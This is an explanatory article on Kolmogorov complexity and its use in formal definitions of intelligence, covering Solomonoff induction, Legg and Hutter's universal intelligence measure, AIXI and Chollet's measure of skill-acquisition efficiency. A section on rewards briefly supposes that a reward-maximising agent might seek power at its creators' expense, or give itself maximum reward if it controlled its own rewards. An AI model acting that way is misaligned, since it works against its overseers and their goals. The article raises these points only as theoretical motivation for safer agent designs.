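# Kolmogorov complexity in definitions of intelligence, and the measures used in its place

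## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and why connect it with intelligence?

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. It is the central quantity of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length. It is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, one of three people who independently arrived at it in the 1960s. An object counts as simple if a short program can produce it, and as random if no program shorter than the object itself can.

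Kolmogorov complexity matters for artificial intelligence because several formal definitions of intelligence include it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used it to weight the environments in which an agent is scored, and François Chollet later used it to define how efficiently a system learns new skills. No algorithm can compute it, so tests of real systems have to measure something else.

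### Programs, machines and bits

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. Five bits are enough to identify any letter of the Latin alphabet, because they have 32 combinations and the alphabet has 26 letters (Shen, 2014, *Algorithmic information theory*). A longer row of bits can represent a novel, a photograph or the record of a chess game. A program is also a row of bits, so its length and the length of the object it prints are in the same unit and can be compared.

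The theory also needs a fixed definition of what it means to run a program. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 with an imaginary machine that moves along a tape, reading or writing one symbol at a time. Its behaviour comes entirely from a finite list of rules, each of the form "in this state, on seeing this symbol, do that and go into that other state". Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows how to write such a list as a string of bits, which another machine can then take as input. A universal machine takes the rules of any other machine, together with some input, and does what that machine would have done. A laptop is a universal machine apart from its limited memory, and so is a programming language such as Python.

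Choose one universal machine, call it U, and keep it fixed as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. Most authors also require every program to mark its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. This requirement will matter for the probabilities below.

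Legg and Hutter explain the idea with a string of a trillion zeros. Written out, it fills 125 gigabytes, but a one-line program that prints 0 a trillion times produces all of it, so the string's complexity is tiny. A record of a trillion coin tosses is just as long, but the shortest program for it will almost certainly have to contain the whole record.

A string of random bits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n−c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. With c = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. The chance that a trillion coin tosses can be shortened by more than 100 bits is below one in 2^100, which is zero for practical purposes.

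A string can be regular in this sense without being statistically regular. Bédard's example is the first ten billion digits of π. Each digit appears about equally often, as does each block of a given length, so a code based on frequencies needs at least 3.3 bits per digit, or some 33 billion bits in all. A program that computes the digits from a known series for π is far shorter. Claude Shannon's information theory, founded in the 1940s, requires a probability distribution over possible messages, while Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single message. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 article, used *War and Peace* to explain why he wanted this change. Measuring the novel's information by probabilities would require placing it in a set of "possible novels" and assigning each one a probability, and he doubted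 that this made sense.

Kolmogorov in fact began with a relative version of the measure. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose y is a long, complicated passage and x is that passage repeated a thousand times. K(x) is roughly K(y), since a program for x has to produce the passage once and then copy it. K(x|y) is very small, because only the copying remains. If y has no bearing on x, K(x|y) is about equal to K(x), and it can never be much larger, since a program can ignore its input. Conditional complexity therefore gives a way to measure how much of x remains to be learned by someone who already knows y.

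### Changing the reference machine

K depends on the choice of U, so an object might be simple in Python and complicated in Lisp. The invariance theorem, the founding result of the field, limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c, the same for every string x, such that the complexities of x on U and on V differ by at most c.

The proof needs only a translator. Because V is universal, there is a program q that makes V imitate U. Let p be the shortest program for x on U. Give V the program q followed by p. V now behaves as U would on p, and prints x. So

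K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length of q

The translator q is the same for every x, so its length is a constant. Swapping the two machines gives the inequality in the other direction, with a translator that makes U imitate V, and c is the length of the longer of the two translators. For example, a short Python program for x combined with a Python interpreter written in Lisp gives a Lisp program for x.

The constant matters little for a large object, since a million-bit translator is only a millionth the length of a trillion-bit string, but for a small object it can be larger than the complexity being measured. Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 carries about the sequence 1100. He reserved his definition for large quantities of information, where he expected the complexities given by different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens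 of thousands.

### A compressed file is an upper bound

If a program prints x, K(x) is at most the length of that program. One such program quotes x in full, so K(x) never exceeds the length of x by more than a small overhead. A programmer who spots a regularity in x can use it to write a shorter program, which lowers the bound. For example, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a loop of about thirty characters that prints a thousand 9s. K of that string is therefore at most about thirty characters, and it is lower if a shorter program exists.

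File compression finds short programs automatically, because a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is a program for the original file. Suppose a 100-megabyte collection of texts shrinks to 25 megabytes, and the unpacking program takes up one megabyte. Then K of the collection is at most about 26 megabytes. A better compressor would lower this bound, but never below K, which Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes as the ultimate limit on how far a general-purpose compressor can shrink a file.

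The size of a compressed file gives only an upper bound on the original's Kolmogorov complexity. An ordinary compressor can reduce the digits of π to about 3.3 bits per digit and no further, although a far shorter program can generate them. Failure to compress a file therefore doesn't prove that it is complex. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about tests of randomness. A sequence that passes every test in a battery may still follow a rule that none of the tests checks for, so we can conclude only that it seems random to those who have examined it.

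Prediction also gives upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov described an early experiment in which researchers at Moscow State University had people guess how literary texts would continue. Someone who guesses most of a text correctly needs only a few extra bits to correct the wrong guesses, so the text has a short description given what the guesser knows about language and style. The estimates came to between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character, compared with about five for a plain code for letters. N. G. Rychkov, who guessed especially well, scored 0.9 to 1.1.

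### From short programs to good predictions

The Moscow guessers turned prediction into compression, and the American researcher Ray Solomonoff had done the reverse. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them, then used those probabilities to extrapolate the sequences.

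His construction is easiest to picture with a coin. Toss it over and over, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and feed the result to the reference machine as if it were a program. Any particular program of length l has a chance of 2^(−l) of turning up. Add up these chances for all the programs whose output begins with x, and the total is the probability that blind chance, working through a computer, produces x:

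M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Short programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), and each extra bit needed to describe x roughly halves its probability. Mathematicians call this kind of probability assignment a universal prior. It is a "prior" because it applies before any evidence is available. Bédard shows that Solomonoff's sum is infinite, and so cannot give a probability, unless programs mark their own ends. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin solved this problem in the mid-1970s by introducing such programs, which are called self-delimiting.

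In Solomonoff induction, the probability that a given symbol comes next is M of the sequence with that symbol appended, divided by M of the sequence so far. In effect, this takes every program that agrees with the data and averages their predictions, with a program's weight halving for each extra bit of length.

The procedure works for a sequence of bits that some program generates without randomness because each mistake eliminates much of the remaining weight. Say the shortest such program has K bits. Its weight is 2^(−K), and it never drops out because it always matches the data. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit had at least half the surviving weight, and all of them drop out. Every mistake therefore at least halves the total. Since the total can never fall below 2^(−K), the predictor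 makes at most K mistakes. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the corresponding result for worlds that include chance. The total deviation between Solomonoff's predictions and those of someone who knew the true probabilities is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true environment. The predictor therefore learns simple worlds faster than complicated ones, without being told in advance which regularity to look for. But its predictions require a sum over infinitely many programs, so no computer can calculate them exactly.

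### Why 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, on the rule that the k-th number is 2k. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula

2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48

fits the four numbers equally well, and gives 58 as the fifth. A little algebra shows where it comes from. The formula equals 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4). The long product is zero when k is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so it leaves the first four numbers alone, and at k = 5 it adds 48. By changing the 2 in front of the product one can make the fifth number anything at all. The data cannot settle the question, because for every possible continuation there is a rule that agrees with all four observations.

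Description length does separate the candidates. If the polynomial takes, say, 30 bits more to write down than "2k", the universal prior gives "2k" about a billion times the weight (2^30). Both rules fit the evidence perfectly, so the evidence doesn't change that ratio. A fifth number of 58 would rule out "2k" despite its larger prior weight. The example shows only the form of the reasoning, because four small numbers are far too little data for the invariance theorem to be useful, and someone could invent a language in which the polynomial is a single symbol.

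Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest rule that fits the observations. Legg and Hutter call it a prior assumption about the world, and it does not follow from the observations themselves. The past success of simple rules cannot justify it either, because that argument already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. David Hume made this objection to inductive reasoning in the eighteenth century. A related modern result is the family of "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets.

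Rathmanner and Hutter answer that such an average treats pure noise as no less likely than structure, which they find absurd for the world we live in. The counting argument above partly supports them. If every string is equally likely, then nearly every string is incompressible and contains nothing to learn, so anyone who expects learning to succeed has already assumed some regularity. This shows that a learner needs some bias, but it doesn't establish Occam's razor, because it leaves open whether program length is the right bias.

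Another argument for program length starts by treating all programs of some great length L as equally likely. A rule that needs only l bits appears among them 2^(L−l) times, because any filler can follow it, so shorter rules get more of the weight even though nobody set out to favour them. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. It seems to me that the argument instead replaces one assumption with another. It now assumes, also without proof, that the world is like the output of a program drawn at random on a particular machine.

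A good prior can still lead to a bad outcome. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve rounds, each "yes" earns the player the note, so any sensible player will say "yes" again. But unknown to the player, anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round will be shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because they take intelligence to be choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, whatever the result.

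### Short descriptions and understanding

Kolmogorov complexity had three founders. According to Bédard, Solomonoff came to it through induction, Kolmogorov through information, and Chaitin through randomness. They published their papers in 1964, 1965 and 1966, respectively. In *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968), Kolmogorov credited Solomonoff with publishing first and said he had reached similar conclusions himself in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work.

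Chaitin's *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) argues that comprehension is compression. In his view, to understand many facts is to explain them from few assumptions, and a scientific theory is in effect a program that calculates the observations. A "theory" as long as the observations would merely copy them. Rathmanner and Hutter extend this idea to intelligence, suggesting that it may be nothing more than the best possible inductive inference combined with the best possible decisions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work by studying idealised agents that start with a Solomonoff-style prior over whole universes, including the agents themselves, and give simpler universes higher probability.

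There are reasons not to fully equate intelligence with finding short descriptions. Kolmogorov pointed out in 1965 that his measure ignores how hard a program is to run, and that some objects have a very short program that would take impractically long to finish. Such a program explains little if nobody can run it to the end. Other subjects have no short description at all. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, measure the complexity of an AI system's environment by the average conditional complexity of the correct output given the input. They prove that when this average is large, a system that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

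The definitions of intelligence built on K depend on a more modest claim, that finding short descriptions is a large part of understanding. If the claim is right, a system that finds shorter rules for what it has seen should also cope better with new cases.

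## How does universal intelligence score an agent?

Universal intelligence is a single number that measures how well an agent does across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, condensed them into the informal definition "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then gave each part of that phrase a mathematical form.

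### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions, such as "left" or "right", and the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An agent is any rule that turns the history so far into a next action, or into a probability for each possible action. How the rule works internally doesn't matter, so the agent can be a program or a person pressing keys. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after each history.

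Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent needs some way to find out its goal. Verbal instructions would exclude any agent without language, and a built-in goal would limit each agent to one task. Animal researchers solve the same problem with food. Similarly, in Legg and Hutter's definition, every agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

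Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $0 or $1. Fair coins give one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best agent always guesses 1. With biased coins, 0 or 2 may be the better guess, and an intelligent agent would notice this after enough rounds.

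Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose a quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of trying things out and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually handles this by shrinking future rewards by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as 0.42, and the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. But any fixed factor favours a particular planning distance, and the distance needed varies by task, since five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess.

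Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a dial. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of agent π in environment μ is then

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

where r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. Any preference for early over late reward is now part of the environment.

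### Weighting the environments

To cover "a wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter include every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Without that restriction, the set would be uncountably infinite. Some environments would have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction still allows chance, because a program can compute that a coin lands heads half the time even though it can't predict a particular series of tosses. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, has uncomputable probabilities.

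This still leaves infinitely many environments, so a plain average is impossible. If every environment had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if every weight were zero, so would be every score. Some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter use the universal prior, which halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. The score of agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

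Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight so that their measure will, on average, reward agents for applying Occam's razor. They reason that a measure of intelligence should do this because people regard using the razor as intelligent.

The weight depends on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment could have intricate connections between actions and observations but give the highest possible reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter count a problem as difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex, so by their standard this environment is trivial. They still give it a tiny weight because Occam's razor is a preference among models of the world, and a full model of this environment is long, even though a good strategy for it is short.

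### Three environments and two agents

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Total | | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.119 | 0.092 |

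Agent B earns more than twice as much reward as agent A but gets a lower score. The 3-bit environment has about 80% of the total weight, so A's lead there outweighs B's much larger leads in the other environments. B would need 0.72 in the 3-bit environment to match A's score. Raising A's reward in the 10-bit environment from 0 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.001 to A's score.

Legg and Hutter use the weighting to explain why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, would score very low. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others. A much simpler program would score higher because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. It keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

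The crude program still misses simple patterns. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. A table of single observations can't capture this pattern, so the agent has to remember the last two rounds. In another environment, resting at the foot of a playground slide earns a small reward every round, while climbing earns nothing at first and then sixteen times the resting reward on the way down. An agent has to look two rewards ahead to choose the climb. Each of these improvements should raise Υ, though Legg and Hutter argue this from the agents' abilities without calculating any scores, and they say such comparisons become hard for more complicated agents. They don't know how a person would score, but they think some learning algorithms might do comparably well because much of the human brain is specialised for input from the human senses.

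### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses actions as if chance had picked its environment with the weights 2^(−K). The weighted sum in Υ is exactly the reward an agent can expect in that situation, so the agent that acts best under this uncertainty also gets the highest Υ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote AIXI's choice of action in round k as one formula:

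a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that would have produced the history so far and would go on to produce a given future, with the programs weighted as in Solomonoff induction. The square bracket is the reward from now until the last round, m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent planning. AIXI takes the best action at each of its own turns and averages over everything the environment might do at each of the environment's turns.

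AIXI is uncomputable, but Hutter reports that an approximation of it learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

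AIXI's top score is less informative than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising for this reason.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates how little this guarantees in any particular environment with the example of a car driven by AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in it, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of the Earth and an ordinary self-driving system would be much safer. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even one that does nothing. For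 any agent and any rival that might be better, there is some history after which the two act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent's action follows and no reward if any other action does. The rival does worse there, so it isn't better in the Pareto sense.

A more useful guarantee would be that AIXI eventually learns to act as well as possible. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can. Leike and Hutter point out that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the course of action it follows, but it may never learn what rewards other actions would have brought, because it stops exploring when its prior makes exploration seem not worthwhile. Researchers have built variants that explore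 more. One of them, BayesExp, approaches the best possible reward on average over time in every computable environment, but it does this by trying actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. Meulemans and colleagues mention another fix, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts on it for a while.

### Does intelligence need rewards?

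Some goals may not come as a stream of numbers from outside the agent. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, proposes using utility functions instead, which assign a value to whole histories. It also objects to the cap on total reward.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the universe contains no rewards, and that a reward is really an interpretation of the state of the world. Humans make this interpretation internally, as when they feel pain on touching something hot. They say a more accurate framework would put a separate goal system between agent and environment, and the cap on reward would belong to that system, but they include the goal system in the environment for convenience. If the agent controlled its own rewards, the framework would be meaningless, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs.

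Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, went further and defined versions of AIXI that maximise any continuous utility function, with or without rewards. They were motivated partly by safety, because an agent that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so they predict only the beginning of a history. With rewards, this means no more reward arrives. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything, and each round counts half as much as the one before. Always taking action 1 is then worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. With a general utility function, someone has to decide what a broken-off history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter work out two readings, one in which the agent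 dies and one in which it doesn't know what follows.

Their work generalises the agent but not the score. Υ can rank agents because they all pursue the same rewards. Comparing agents with different utility functions would need some other common scale.

### The influence of very simple environments

In the example above, one environment held 80% of the weight. The weight in the full sum is similarly concentrated. The weights add up to at most 1, so for any margin of error, a finite list of mostly simple environments determines the score to within that margin. If describing chess took 500 bits, playing it perfectly would add less than 10^(−150) to an agent's score.

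Legg and Hutter regard the low score of a narrow specialist as correct. That defence applies to Deep Blue but not to agent B, which earned at least half the available reward in all three environments, while A did well in only one. B seems more intelligent by the informal definition, which refers to a "wide range of environments", but the formula ranks A higher.

An environment with a short description can still be hard. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a game of Go against a perfect opponent has a short description, because a short program could find the perfect moves by searching every possible game, although no real computer would finish. Some heavily weighted environments may therefore be very demanding. But the environments with the shortest descriptions carry the most weight, and which ones those are depends on the reference machine.

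The concentration of weight also lets an agent score well by memorisation. Leike and Hutter, who discount future rewards, show that an agent can come as close as it likes to AIXI's score by following a table of what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, if k is large enough, and then repeating one action forever. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this sort of consequence. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and they replied that they did not care whether an agent with a high Υ was clever or absurdly inefficient inside. They consider efficiency a separate quality, so a rat that could solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. Speed of learning does affect Υ, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards.

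### Are simple environments more likely?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticize the weights most directly, in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. Υ has the form of a Bayesian calculation, which gives each possible state of the world a probability and averages the results. They find "simplicity" too vague to supply the probabilities, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They observe that simple and complex things exist together, such as particles and galaxies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific hypotheses.

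The charge of vagueness does not apply to Υ, because K is exact once the reference machine is fixed. The charge about likelihood is harder to answer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is sympathetic to Occam's razor but acknowledges that serious difficulties remain in justifying it without circularity. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues, as quoted by Dominitz and Manski, calls it the most important philosophical tool for science, but that description does not justify the principle.

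Legg and Hutter's own 2007 reasoning holds up better because it rests mainly on what people call intelligent, as when a test marks 10 as the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8. On this reading, the weight 2^(−K) is part of what "intelligence" means rather than a prediction about the world. A high Υ therefore does not guarantee success in our world unless our world is one of the simple ones.

Part of the preference for simplicity follows from the mathematics. If infinitely many weights have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero along the list. Only finitely many environments have descriptions below a given length, so beyond some level of complexity every environment must have a small weight under any such scheme. The weights need not halve with each extra bit, however, and a scheme could still favour environments of around 1,000 bits. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*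 (2023) treats Υ as one member of a family of measures that allow any non-negative weights.

Dominitz and Manski describe two decision rules that need no probabilities. Maximin compares agents by their worst result, and minimax regret compares them by their largest regret. Regret is the gap between the best reward available in an environment and the reward the agent gets there.

Neither the worst result nor the largest regret can rank agents across all computable environments. One environment never gives any reward, so every agent's worst result is 0. Other environments give a reward of 1 only to an agent whose first n actions match a hidden sequence. With two possible actions there are 2^n sequences, so every agent produces at least one of them with probability 2^(−n) or less. In the environment that rewards that sequence, the agent's regret is at least 1 − 2^(−n). Since n can be as large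 as one likes, the upper limit on regret is 1 for every agent, and they all tie.

The two rules are useful only after someone has narrowed the list of environments. Dominitz and Manski would narrow it using credible evidence and assumptions, and they suggest that intelligence may itself be the ability to specify a realistic list. They concede that this moves the vagueness from the word "intelligence" to the word "realistic".

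## How does Chollet define intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill it gains at new tasks relative to what it knew at the start and what it experienced while learning. Like Legg and Hutter, he built his definition on Kolmogorov complexity, but he rejected their aim of ranking every agent on one absolute scale. Dominitz and Manski wanted the list of environments narrowed before agents are compared, and Chollet does this openly. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is a useful concept even though a very fit person who can run, swim and climb would not survive long on Venus. Human intelligence, he argues, is also general only within limits, so any measure of it needs a stated range of tasks, or scope. He recommends the tasks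 that matter to people.

### Buying skill

Most tests of AI measure skill at a known task. Chollet objects that a developer can increase this skill as much as they like without making the system any better at learning.

One way to give a system skill without making it more intelligent is to build in knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve an IQ-test question and writes the method as a program, the program will answer correctly, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The other way is to add training data. Chollet describes a lookup table that responds to a new situation by finding the most similar recorded one and repeating the action stored with it. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would generalise no better than it did at the start, because its rule for finding the most similar situation never changes.

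Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people because nobody is born knowing chess. Someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could have learned many other things the same way. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in some other way. In *Future of AI*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet makes the same point about a student who has memorised the last three years of exam questions. The examiner has to set a new problem to tell that student from one who understands the subject.

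*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) instead treats efficiency in learning as a dimension separate from intelligence. By its definition, a language model that consistently answers correctly in some domain is still intelligent in that domain after its developers freeze it so that it can never learn again. Chollet would call the frozen model a product of intelligence, like a written proof. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one, so part of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" means. But a buyer who needs one fixed job done can reasonably care only about skill, while a buyer who can't predict the jobs needs to know how well the system learns.

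### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet's formal set-up separates the learner, called the intelligent system, from the skill programs it produces. A task generates situations and scores responses to them. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. Only the skill programs respond to situations. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a network it has trained for one game is a skill program.

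The interaction starts with a training phase. At each step the task generates a situation, and the system writes a skill program without having seen the situation. The program responds to the situation, and the task returns a score and some feedback, which may be complete, partial or empty. The system uses the feedback to revise its internal state. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. It depends on both the task and the system, so the set-up can describe a teacher choosing lessons as well as a learner choosing what to try.

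When training ends, the system generates a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, this program responds to a new series of situations without further help from the system. Its skill is its average total score over all possible evaluation runs of the task. A program solves the task if its skill reaches the task's threshold, θ.

Chollet warns against treating the evaluation phase as a school exam. A child taking an exam keeps thinking and adapting, which Chollet would model as further training steps with blank feedback. He freezes the skill program only to measure what the system has achieved by a given moment.

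### Difficulty, priors and experience

Three quantities go into the score, and Kolmogorov complexity defines all of them. (Chollet writes it H, but it is the same quantity as K.) Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, and let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is

GD = K(Sol | TrainSol) / K(Sol)

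If Sol is 1,000 bits long and someone who already has TrainSol needs another 600 bits to write it, GD is 0.6. If TrainSol already passes the evaluation, a short instruction to copy it is enough, so GD is close to 0.

Chollet's prose describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that is "explained by" the training solution, but this formula gives the fraction left unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he then says that a task has zero difficulty when the shortest training solution is already good enough, and the prose version would give that task a difficulty of 1.

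This version of GD ignores what the learner knew beforehand. For the final score Chollet uses "developer-aware" difficulty, which also supplies the system's initial state, IS₀, as free input:

GD = K(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / K(Sol)

This is the part of the solution that neither the training solution nor anything the developers built in accounts for. From here on, GD means this version.

Priors, P, are the fraction of the solution that the initial system does account for:

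P = [K(Sol) − K(Sol | IS₀)] / K(Sol)

Only relevant knowledge counts toward P. A system with a huge memory of unrelated facts has nearly the same P as one without it, because those facts don't shorten the description of Sol.

Experience, E, is the amount of relevant and new information that the system receives during training. Chollet calculates it step by step. At step t, the system is in state IS_t and receives some data, and the information on offer is the number of bits by which the data would shorten the description of Sol:

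E = sum over steps t of [K(Sol | IS_t) − K(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / K(Sol)

Noise and material the system has already absorbed add nothing to E. When a system learns slowly, however, the same information counts again at each step until the system absorbs it. Suppose every step offers the same 300 bits about a 1,000-bit solution. A learner that absorbs all of them at once has an E of 0.3, however many steps follow. A learner that absorbs 30 bits per step has 300 left to absorb at the first step, 270 at the second and 240 at the third. Over ten steps, these amounts add up to 1,650 bits, or an E of 1.65.

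### Two systems on one task

Chollet's full measure, for systems that only have to reach the threshold, is

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × sum over curricula C of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the evaluator places on solving the task, and p(C) is the probability that training follows curriculum C. The sum includes only curricula that lead to a solution, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half its score. The main term is GD / (P + E).

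Suppose two systems both reliably reach the threshold on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long.

| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 (400 bits) | 0.2 (200 bits) | 0.3 (300 bits) | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 (200 bits) | 0.7 (700 bits) | 0.1 (100 bits) | 0.25 |

A's score is more than three times B's because B started with 700 of the 1,000 bits, while A started with less and had to learn more. A comparison of training data alone would favor B, which needed only a third as much experience.

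B's head start lowers its score in two ways. It raises P in the denominator, and it lowers GD in the numerator because the part of the solution that the initial system supplies no longer counts as unexplained. GD can't exceed 1 − P by more than a few bits' worth, so B's GD could not have been much above 0.3. A system that starts with the whole solution built in scores about zero, however well it performs. Reliability also affects the score, so B would score higher than A if B always reached the threshold and A did so in fewer than 31% of its training runs.

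A's priors and experience together cover only 500 of the 1,000 bits. That is possible because P and E measure information about the shortest solution, whereas a learner may reach the threshold with a different program. If A's final state determined the shortest solution, P + E would have to be at least 1, because a learner that uses no randomness can get the bits only from its initial state or its training. A's score could then be no higher than its GD. So the measure depends partly on whether a learner arrives at the shortest solution or another that works equally well, which seems to have little to do with efficiency.

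Chollet writes that quantifying a system's prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and at the same threshold. The most intelligent of these is the one that needs the least experience to reach that threshold. His formula leaves out computing time and energy. He suggests that others could add them, but he thought information efficiency was the most useful thing to measure at the time.

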